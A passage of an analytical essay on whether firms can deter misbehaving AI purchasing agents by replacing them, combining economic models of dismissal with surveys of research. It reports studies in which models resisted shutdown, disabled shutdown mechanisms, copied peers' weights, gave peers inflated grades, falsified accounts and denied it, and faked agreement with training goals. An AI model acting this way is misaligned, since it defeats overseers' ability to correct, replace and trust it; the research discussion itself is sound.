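The political model's long-run guarantee also depends on an endless supply of independent candidates. Kartik and colleagues note that with a finite pool, selection could be certain to succeed only if the pool contained at least one good type. A firm choosing among a handful of related AI models can't assume that. Even if it finds a good one, the developer may withdraw it a year later. The guarantee also fails when politicians sometimes leave office for outside reasons, although voters can still have a good politician most of the time if such departures are rare.

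Another difficulty is that the manufacturer, unlike the voters in this model, will face the later results of its decisions. Kartik and colleagues could not establish whether their guarantee holds for a single principal who plans ahead. Such a principal may dismiss an agent now for the sake of later gains, which makes it harder to predict how likely the agent is to build a reputation.

### When all the agents misbehave at once

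So far the manufacturer has had one agent to dismiss. If it has many similar agents, they may all misbehave at once. Tenev's "too many to fail" problem arises even though the manager in the model can commit to a dismissal policy in advance, because mass dismissal would cost too much to be worth promising.

Suppose the manufacturer runs a separate agent at each of 20 plants and values good behaviour at $60,000 per agent. The first replacement costs $10,000, the second $20,000, the third $30,000 and so on, as the firm runs short of staff who can test and install new agents. Replacing 11 agents costs $660,000, which equals the value of their good behaviour. Replacing 12 costs $780,000, which is more than the $720,000 their good behaviour is worth. If the agents behave only when misconduct is certain to lead to dismissal, the threat works against at most 11 offenders. If all 20 agents were copies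 of one model and favoured the same suppliers, the number of offenders would be well above that limit.

The firm could threaten to dismiss only some of the offenders, chosen at random. If a 50% chance of dismissal were enough to deter each agent, the firm would have to replace only ten of the twenty, at a cost of $550,000, much less than the $1.2 million that good behaviour from all twenty would be worth. The threat would be credible for up to 46 agents. But the agents would have to care enough about their posts for a 50% risk to deter them.

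Tenev suggests another remedy, a publicly known order of punishment. If a traffic officer can stop only one car but always stops the first in any group of speeders, nobody wants to be first, and the group breaks up. A firm could announce that it will always dismiss the longest-serving offender. The longest-serving worker then behaves, so the next most senior becomes the likely target, and so on down the list. This might work with several vendors, but it is less likely to work with copies of one model, since each copy would have to know its place in the order and behave differently because of it.

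Tenev includes generative AI among the technologies that workers may fail to check. If everyone in the firm relies on the same language model without checking its work, the firm can't credibly threaten to fire them all when the model fails. Even a worker who discovers a flaw may keep quiet and go on using the model. For the manufacturer, this could lower q, because the staff who ought to notice that the purchasing agents are overpaying may have little fear of dismissal themselves.

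Paying people for results removes the problem in Tenev's model, because workers then lose money when the technology fails even if they keep their jobs. The manufacturer could similarly tie a vendor's fee to the prices its agent pays. That would give the vendor a reason to fix the agent without any threat of dismissal, provided the manufacturer could reliably estimate what the prices should have been.

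### What the firm has to arrange

The basic condition assumed that the firm dismisses every agent it catches. If it acts on only a fraction m of the misconduct it detects, the largest gain it can deter falls to

mqδW/(1 − δ)

With the original numbers and m = 0.2, the threat deters gains up to 9 instead of 45. Hiring more auditors raises q, but that makes no difference if the firm never acts on what they find.

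When candidates are identical and switching is expensive, the firm will probably need to commit itself in advance to replacing an agent that misbehaves. Its contract with the vendor could end automatically if an audit finds overpayments above 2%. The firm could also commit to buying from a second supplier, which would make switching cheaper. The termination rule needs an accurate audit, because dismissing well-behaved agents by mistake reduces deterrence, as does failing to catch those that misbehave.

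Alternatively, the vendor could put up a bond, a sum of money that it forfeits if its agent misbehaves. The firm would then not need to threaten dismissal. Shapiro and Stiglitz considered bonds for workers and saw a serious flaw: the employer can keep the money by falsely accusing the worker, and outsiders usually can't tell who is right. A purchasing agent's conduct may be easier to judge than a worker's effort, because the software can record every quote it received and every order it placed, and an independent auditor could compare them.

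The firm can improve detection and commit to acting on what it detects, but it has less control over whether the agent values its post. If neither the software nor the company behind it would lose anything from dismissal, W is zero, and even a threat that is certain to be carried out has no deterrent effect.

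## Who loses when an AI agent is replaced?

When the manufacturer fires a human buyer, the person who placed the bad orders loses their salary. If it drops an AI purchasing agent, the loss could fall on the copy running at the time, on the model, or on the developer that earns money from it. The threat of replacement deters only if someone who stands to lose can also change how the agent behaves.

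A running copy of the agent controls the order it is placing, but if it takes twenty minutes to buy cartons, it will finish long before the firm reviews its vendors. Even if it valued its own continuation, it would lose nothing from a decision made next month. The model lasts longer, though it is usually sold to many other customers. The developer has years of revenue at stake but can change the agent's conduct only indirectly, mainly by retraining the model.

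### What an agent would have to care about

Even if an agent runs long enough for dismissal to affect it, the threat of dismissal won't influence its behavior unless it cares whether it continues. It may still behave well for other reasons.

An agent that cares about staying deployed may protect its place by behaving well or by other means, such as hiding misconduct. In the last section's main example, the agent would lose 90 if dismissed and the firm caught misconduct half the time, so the expected loss of 45 outweighed a gain of, say, 40. Now suppose the agent can give up 5 to hide its misconduct, which cuts the chance of getting caught to 10%. Its expected loss is then only 5 + 9 = 14, so it misbehaves and hides it. Raising the loss from dismissal to 450 would restore deterrence, because even hidden misconduct would then carry an expected loss of 50. But it would also raise the most the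 agent would give up for that concealment from 36 to 180.

An agent may instead care about outcomes and not about who brings them about. Suppose its aim is for certain carton makers to get the firm's orders, which is worth 10 to it in each period. If its successor favours the same carton makers, it loses nothing by going. In the earlier model of partly similar candidates, a bad agent's replacement is good with probability (1 − ρ)(1 − p). If a good replacement would achieve none of the old agent's aim, dismissal costs the old agent, per period,

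W = 10(1 − ρ)(1 − p)

The table uses p = 0.2, with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5 as before.

| ρ | Loss per period from dismissal (W) | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The factor (1 − ρ)(1 − p) also determined how much the firm could expect to gain from a better replacement. The replacement's behaviour did not affect deterrence when the agent valued its own post. But when an agent cares only about outcomes, similarity among the candidates weakens both selection and deterrence.

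*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem assumes, among other things, that an agent cares about what follows from shutdown but not about whether anyone has tampered with the shutdown button. The agent will then try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without shutdown, and will try to cause it if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. If the agent expects a successor to do exactly what it would have done, the theorem does not imply that it will try to do either.

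### Does a running copy have anything to lose?

Kolt argues that AI agents may lack the self-interest that incentive schemes rely on. Paying a manager in shares works because the manager wants money, but an agent with no use for money has no reason to work harder for it. A designer could make an agent care about its own resources, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

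An agent without this kind of self-interest might still act to keep its place. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, continuing to operate helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all try to avoid shutdown. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats this as the main way an AI could come to preserve itself, but adds that people might also give an AI the goal of self-preservation, either deliberately or in an attempt to make it more human-like. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes the self-preserving behaviour seen in experiments to systems pursuing goals with tools and some awareness of their situation, rather than to a survival instinct.

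The experiments mostly fit that reading. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

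Thorstad reports that a Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. This is hard to reconcile with a strong attachment to the role, but it fits an agent that wants the work finished and does not mind who finishes it.

Two other findings support this. *SchemeArena* (2026) measured scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of aims that the principal would not approve of. Giving four models an explicit long-term goal raised their scheming rates to between 74% and 81%, and adding pressure made little further difference. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that sabotage and blackmail to avoid shutdown almost vanished when prompts stopped stressing the importance of the original goal. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme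 to protect other AI models*, notes that the DeepMind researchers almost never saw that emphasis in business prompts.

These tests threatened the copy with shutdown in the middle of its work, whereas an employer usually threatens dismissal for poor results. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Survive at All Costs*. They had four models manage a company's accounts and told each one that it would be dismissed after consecutive losses. The company made a profit for two years and then lost money for three. Every report was accurate in the profitable years, but in the last year three of the models reported a false profit in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five. In many of these runs the model also altered the underlying records, and three of the four models later denied this even when the researchers showed them evidence.

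This is what one would expect from the example of the agent that covers its tracks. The evidence is limited. Each model had only five runs, and because the threat was present in good years as well as bad, the results don't separate its effect from the effect of having bad news to report. But they give the manufacturer a reason not to tell a purchasing agent that poor figures will get it replaced, at least when the agent also writes up those figures.

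Models differ widely in how they respond to the prospect of shutdown. In a larger test of 20 models, Lu and colleagues asked each model to write one thought that users would see and one that they wouldn't, and in each to choose between accepting shutdown and avoiding it in a harmful way. In private, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose the harmful option, although it refused to answer two-thirds of the questions. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option 93% of the time in private and 1% of the time in public. Asking for a hidden thought may encourage a model to invent a more harmful one, so these figures are weak evidence of what a model would do when deployed.

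### Agents that protect one another

An agent might also respond to a threat against another agent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested this on eight models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and, from Chinese developers, DeepSeek's V3.1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7.

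In the scenarios, a model working for a fictional AI company had to assess another model's work or manage the files that contained the other model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the first model to prevent this, but all eight models sometimes did. They gave the other model better marks than it deserved, interfered with the shutdown process or moved its files to safety. Some complied only when they expected people to be watching.

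The highest rates came from Google's models. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another location in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking that the other model be allowed to appeal. Repeated tests of Gemini 3 Flash have shown the same general pattern but noticeably different figures, so the rates seem sensitive to changes in the model or the set-up.

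Models protected cooperative peers most strongly, but they also protected peers that had been uncooperative. The presence of a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when it knew of a peer and 1% of the time when it did not. Google DeepMind had blamed earlier results on prompts that stressed the model's goal, but these prompts did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied a peer's weights even in software that companies use to run real agents.

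Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found a similar effect in a separate experiment with four models. Adding a peer to the scenario raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the models overrode the shutdown decision, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied fully.

Critics doubt that such tests reveal a stable motive. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios, in *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), that models trained on human writing could be expected to protect others, since people do. Other critics suspect that the models recognised the scenarios as simulations. Yujin Potter, a co-author of the study, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not imply an intrinsic motive. The researchers list role-play, patterns in the training data and an over-general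 idea of harm learned in safety training among the possible causes. Fortune (2026) reported that they also suggested a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity".

Solidarity among AIs seems the less likely explanation, because in later tests models protected human employees facing dismissal about as much as they protected AI agents facing shutdown. Whichever explanation is right, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) gives a reason for caution about striking examples by comparing research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Nim once produced a "sentence" of sixteen signs, but it was a repeated plea for an orange with no grammatical structure.

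If the manufacturer uses one AI agent to audit another and the auditor is lenient, whatever its motive, misconduct is less likely to be caught and the threat of replacement deters less. The manufacturer could leave the consequences of a bad report out of the auditor's instructions, since the models in the study protected their peers after reading what would happen to those peers.

### Does the model mind who comes next?

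A model would normally continue to exist after losing the manufacturer's business, because its developer would go on running it for other customers. The developer may also keep the weights after it withdraws the model from sale. As Kahn notes, Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it will try to preserve the weights of retired models. A model that valued its own existence would therefore have little reason to fear losing any one customer.

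Retraining would be a bigger threat to a model that cared about keeping its present aims, because it changes the weights directly. The model might respond by hiding those aims. Yang lists three stages of preservation behaviour, and the first is faking agreement with the goals of training to avoid a change in preferences.

The best evidence on how models view their successors comes from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 23 models the same pair of performance scores twice, first telling each model that it was the system in use and then that it was the proposed replacement. The replacement always scored better on average. A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, but installing the new one when it was the new one. The rate of bias ranged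 from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% for 13 of the models.

Resistance fell when the replacement looked more like a continuation of the old system. When two versions of the model Qwen3-30B were told that the new system was fine-tuned from the old one, the rate of resistance fell from 77% to 68% in the standard version and from 33% to 17% in the version that reasons at length before answering. The second drop is less certain because that version's starting rate varied by about 15 points between runs.

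Migliarini and colleagues also used real model names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but accepted replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had better scores than it did, only 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger, even some with lower scores, so its low rate of bias may reflect deference more than good judgement.

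Agents that care about outcomes and trust a successor from the same family to share their aims would behave roughly this way. But the models often justified their choice by citing compatibility with existing systems, which can be a legitimate reason to stay with one developer, so the behavior isn't proof of such motives. The researchers could not tell whether the preference came from what the models had read about product families or from deliberate tuning.

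Either way, the manufacturer should be wary of asking its purchasing agent to help choose a replacement. The agent may steer it towards a model from the same developer, which is more likely to share the fault the firm wants to escape. The bias was also strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, which would often be the case if the candidates were similar.

### What the developer can lose

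Developers value money and reputation even if their AI systems do not. Kolt cites an argument by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that makers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage and could train their systems to take this into account. Losing customers could then change how a model behaves.

Suppose the developer sells the purchasing agent directly and makes $70,000 a year from each customer, as the vendors did in the earlier example. Retraining the model to remove its bias would cost $7 million. With δ = 0.9, permanently losing a customer costs the developer $630,000, so retraining would be profitable only if it kept at least 12 customers from leaving, and losing the manufacturer alone would not justify it.

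The manufacturer also has little incentive to leave just to prompt retraining. It would pay the $150,000 switching cost itself, while most of the benefit of retraining would go to customers who had stayed. Each customer might reasonably wait for the others to leave first.

Even a well-coordinated departure by customers would achieve little if the developer could satisfy them without removing the fault. If customers audited only orders above $5,000, the developer could train the agent to take the lowest quote on those orders and leave its conduct on smaller ones unchanged. Migliarini and colleagues similarly warn developers not to train models on their benchmark, because a better score could hide the misaligned behaviour without affecting its cause. If customers couldn't see the overpayment, they would have no reason to leave.

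Customers would also have no reason to leave if they could see that every rival's model had the same fault. A developer that knew this could keep selling the faulty model without worrying about losing customers.

### When unhappy customers trade places

Customers may leave anyway if they don't know that the rivals are just as bad. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman's book about how firms discover and recover from a drop in quality, explains why this might not help. Dissatisfied customers can stop buying, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit alerts managers by reducing revenue. If too few customers leave, managers may not notice, and if too many leave at once, the firm may fail before it can fix the problem. It therefore helps to have some alert customers who leave quickly and some inert ones who stay, so that the firm has time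 and money to recover.

This works if the departing customers go to firms whose quality has held up. If quality has slipped throughout the industry, each firm loses some of its own unhappy customers but gains some of its rivals'. Suppose three AI vendors have 1,000 customers each, and every year a tenth of each vendor's customers leave, split evenly between the other two. Each vendor loses 100 customers and gains 100, so its revenue doesn't change. The 300 customers who moved spent $150,000 each on switching, or $45 million in total, and still have the same problem.

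Hirschman concluded that a monopoly could be better than competition in these circumstances. Customers with nowhere else to go would complain to the one firm responsible, which might act on the complaints. With several firms, customers could switch back and forth without any firm learning that something was wrong.

The argument applies especially to new products whose faults appear only in use. Customers may try one brand after another, all equally faulty, before anyone puts effective pressure on the makers to improve. Competition is then convenient for the makers, because customers who might have complained keep searching for a better product that doesn't exist. Hirschman suggested that the makers might collude to preserve competition. Even if nobody could fix the fault, a monopoly might leave customers better off, since they would learn to live with the fault and stop wasting effort on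 the search. Hirschman saw a political parallel in party competition, which can turn deep discontent with a system into milder discontent with whichever party is in power.

Hirschman's argument concerns managers who have failed to notice a problem. It is less persuasive about managers who know of the problem and can estimate the value of fixing it. In the example, a vendor that removed the bias would keep the 100 customers it now loses each year and might still attract 100 from its rivals, for a net gain of 100. If it were the only faulty vendor, fixing the model would end a net loss of 100 customers a year, which is the same improvement. The incentive to fix the fault is therefore just as large when every vendor has it, as long as customers can recognise the better model. But when every vendor has the fault, none sees the fall in revenue that would have prompted it to look for the fault.

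A vendor can also find out by counting departures separately from arrivals and asking customers why they left, or the manufacturer can send it the audit showing $400,000 in overpayments. Complaining costs much less than switching and shows the developer what to fix. But Hirschman also thought that complaints are more effective when the customer might otherwise leave, and a vendor whose rivals all favour the same carton makers may doubt that the manufacturer has a better alternative.

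## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Switching to another developer's model will rid the manufacturer of its agents' habits only if the new model doesn't share them. Much of the evidence on how similar models are comes from tests with known answers, where researchers can compare which questions different models get wrong.

### Why agreement alone proves little

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions, compared with 25% if each is only 50% accurate. Agreement therefore rises as models improve, even when their mistakes are unrelated.

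Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with four options, and each gets 100 wrong.

| | If mistakes were independent | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 840 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Both wrong, same answer | about 3 | 24 |
| Both wrong, different answers | about 7 | 16 |

The two models give the same answer to 864 questions, not far above the 813 expected by chance. But they are both wrong on 40 questions, rather than the 10 that chance would produce, so the correlation between their errors is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.33. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they picked randomly among the three wrong options.

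Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both effects in one measure:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The example pair scores (0.864 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.27, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model splits its probability 51–49 between two answers and the other splits it 49–51, they count as nearly alike even though their top answers differ.

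### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face covered 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Random wrong answers would have matched 13% of the time, but the average pair of models matched 42% of the time. Stanford's Helm leaderboard covered 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options. The average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

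Having the same developer explained little of this. On Helm, two models from the same company matched 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added about 7 points, sharing a base architecture about 8, and the same difference in accuracy 5.

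Individual pairs of models can also make the same mistakes despite coming from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models and compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. A firm that replaces its agent with a rival developer's best model may therefore be choosing among the models whose mistakes are most alike.

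Models can give the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline for 38 models, including GPT-5.6. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. On average across ten sets of questions, shared failures were still more common than this baseline predicted. However, the baseline doesn't account for some questions being harder overall, so part of the remaining excess may come from difficulty.

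Tieman and Markou also found a way to spot pairs of models that fail together less often. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, after adjusting for how often each character appeared. Texts compress better together when they share patterns. Excess shared failure fell from 0.17 among pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.09 among those with the least similar. It showed no such drop among pairs whose answers were less similar in meaning.

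### What shared mistakes do in practice

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which AI models rank applicants and each firm interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of them were probably unsuitable for the job. The share was only slightly higher when all the models came from one company. If every firm had used the same model and the same job description, 75% would have got no interviews. Similarly, if the manufacturer's agent overlooks a carton maker, many of the agents used by the manufacturer's rivals could overlook it too.

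In a version where each firm could hire one person, the firms got the best applicants when they used the latest model from each of five developers, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. The manufacturer could likewise do worse with an unusual agent than with an accurate one.

Similarity also makes mistakes harder to catch. When one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that models overrated less accurate models, and often overrated models from their own company most. Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends to models from other companies. All nine models they used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. If the manufacturer uses an AI auditor from a second developer, the auditor may still approve a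 mistaken order if it would have made the same mistake.

### Forecasting errors

Forecasting tests models on questions with less obvious right answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the predicted probability minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the average over the three pairs of models was 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro says the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

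These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because each forecaster's error depends partly on the outcome, which is the same for all of them. If two forecasters each flip a coin to choose between 30% and 70%, for events that happen half the time, their forecasts are independent but their errors have a correlation of 0.86. Both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. The comparison with people is fair only if researchers calculated the human figure in the same way, on questions that were equally hard to predict.

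All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which may be a more telling result.

The models in Spiro's study are several generations old. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues tested newer ones on 113 Metaculus questions in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026). They compared the models' forecasts rather than their errors, which avoids the problem with errors. The forecasts from GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 were close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Those from xAI's Grok 4 were further away, as were those from an open OpenAI model that the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting.

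Aitchison and colleagues then searched for the best way to combine five forecasts. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, so these two models from rival companies were nearly interchangeable. The test was small, and all the models received the same background research, which may have made their forecasts more alike. But the results suggest that similarity varies a good deal between developers, and that averaging it over the whole market could hide a useful alternative.

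### How many independent opinions are there?

The formula given earlier for AI agents that audit one another, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), turns a correlation r into an effective number of independent opinions. It follows from how much averaging helps. If n errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m, so the effective number of models is the m that makes this equal to the variance of the average of the correlated errors. For Spiro's three models, the effective number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters would count as about 2.1 independent ones. The figure of 1.2 correctly describes how little averaging improves the forecasts, but it has the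 same problem as the correlation between forecasting errors, because three of the coin-flipping forecasters would count as only 1.1.

Larger groups of models don't do much better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

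Human annotators' mistakes on these items are also correlated, but less strongly. Across three sets of items, Kohli's effective numbers were 2.2 to 2.5 for the models and 4.0 to 5.8 for the annotators.

The effective number of independent opinions in a group of models depends on what the opinions are used for. Using the same kind of items, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth only about two independent votes on whether an answer was right. The same models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people for reproducing the whole spread of human opinion, including minority views, and 4.2 to 6.5 by a measure of how varied their departures from human opinion were. So a group of models can look fairly varied and still add little accuracy.

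For a firm thinking of changing developers, the correlation between errors across model families matters more than the overall correlation. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a smaller gap among 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Two models with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to 1.31 independent models, compared with 1.37 at a correlation of 0.46.

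Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. As with the five candidate agents earlier, the correlation between two models doesn't determine how often all of them fail. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, a firm that relied on the average correlation could be too optimistic about finding any model on the market that avoids a given mistake.

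### Are the questions simply hard?

In the example at the start of this section, two models with 90% accuracy both failed on 40 questions instead of 10. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 questions are so easy that both models always get them right. On each of the other 250, each model has a 40% chance of failing, independently of the other model. On average, each model then gets 100 questions wrong, and both are wrong on 250 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 40. In this case, the correlation of 0.33 comes entirely from differences in difficulty between the questions.

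Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection to much of the research. By monoculture they mean that models agree more than independent models would, and they argue that the answer depends on what counts as independent. Their alternative comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. It gives the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

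Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the total into a probability. Under the theory, the models are independent once these values are fixed, so any remaining correlation counts as monoculture. Jo and colleagues also applied the formula to each answer option separately, which allows for tempting wrong answers.

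When they accounted for question difficulty in this way in data from the same two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used, the measured correlations shrank sharply. On Helm the correlations almost disappeared, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Kim and colleagues had acknowledged that their measure did not allow for some questions being harder than others.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share can make a question look hard. To show this, they first compared only OpenAI's models and found almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other developers, excess correlation appeared among the OpenAI models, because the added models could answer some of the questions that had looked hard. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models being compared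 make the same mistakes. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the Helm models were independent or too alike for the method to work. The Hugging Face models, however, fell into two groups that seemed to match who had made the models and how, but did not match their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. They concluded that some monoculture was present.

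Other studies found that difficulty explained much less. In Kohli's main set of items, it accounted for only 7% of the gap between the models' actual accuracy and the accuracy of independent judges, or 14% when the items were divided more finely. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. Much of the difference from Jo and colleagues' findings may come from the definition of "hard". Kohli counted an item as hard if people disagreed about it, whereas Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' failures. If people find a question easy but nearly every model gets it wrong, it counts as a shared error under Kohli's definition but would appear hard in Jo and colleagues' analysis.

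If the manufacturer's current agent and its rival would overpay on the same 40 orders, changing agents won't fix those errors, whatever the reason they share them. The reason matters more when the firm decides what to do instead. If the orders are hard for everyone, the firm could simplify the specifications or wait for more capable models. If the agents share a mistake that a careful buyer would avoid, the firm needs an agent with different training or a person to check those orders.

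Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested language models on several prediction tasks and found some support for two opposite fears. One is that every model will make the same decision, and the other is that equally accurate models will treat the same person differently for no good reason. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and rewording the prompt alone changed some of a single model's decisions.

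### From shared errors to shared dispositions

These correlations, including the 0.77, should not be used as values of ρ in the earlier model of dismissal. They measure how much more likely one model is to fail on a question if the other fails on it, whereas ρ measures how much more likely one candidate is to have a bad trait if another has it. Two models could fail on many of the same freight calculations because both are weak at arithmetic, yet favour different carton makers. Two others could answer every test question correctly and both favour the same expensive carton maker.

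Errors are better evidence of a disposition when they consistently lean in one direction. Spiro's three models all overestimated the chance of "yes". When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, about half of their mistakes were false reports of a contradiction, although contradiction was the right answer for only about a sixth of the items. Difficulty alone would not explain why the errors of models from seven families lean the same way. These tendencies are still very different from favouring a supplier or hiding a loss, and whether models share values or forms of misconduct needs separate evidence.

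The manufacturer could test for a shared preference directly by giving the same 1,000 past orders to its current agent, a rival's agent and a few careful human buyers. If both agents and the buyers overpay on an order, it was probably a hard one. If both agents repeatedly choose the same expensive carton maker and the buyers do not, the rival's agent probably has the same fault that the manufacturer is trying to avoid by switching.

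## Do models from different developers share values and misbehaviour?

Researchers have mostly found that models from different developers have very similar values, but have found large differences in how those models behave in situations that invite misconduct.

### Similar priorities

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that ten models favoured, five from American developers and five from Chinese ones. They collected 3,000 Reddit dilemmas about work, money, education, relationships and ethics, and turned each into five multiple-choice questions. The four options in a question each expressed a different value from a list of ten that psychologists use to compare people across cultures, such as security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. A model's profile is the share of its choices that went to each value. Every pair of model profiles had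 a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47 people who answered a sample of the questions, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The contrast with people is probably smaller than it looks, because each person answered only about 107 questions, while nine of the ten models answered 75,000 (15,000 questions in five wordings). Chance typically moves each share by about 3 percentage points with 107 answers, but by only about 0.1 with 75,000. Suppose the ten shares in a person's true profile typically differ from their average by 3 points. Two people with that profile would show a correlation of only about 0.5 on average, while two models with it would show one of 0.999.

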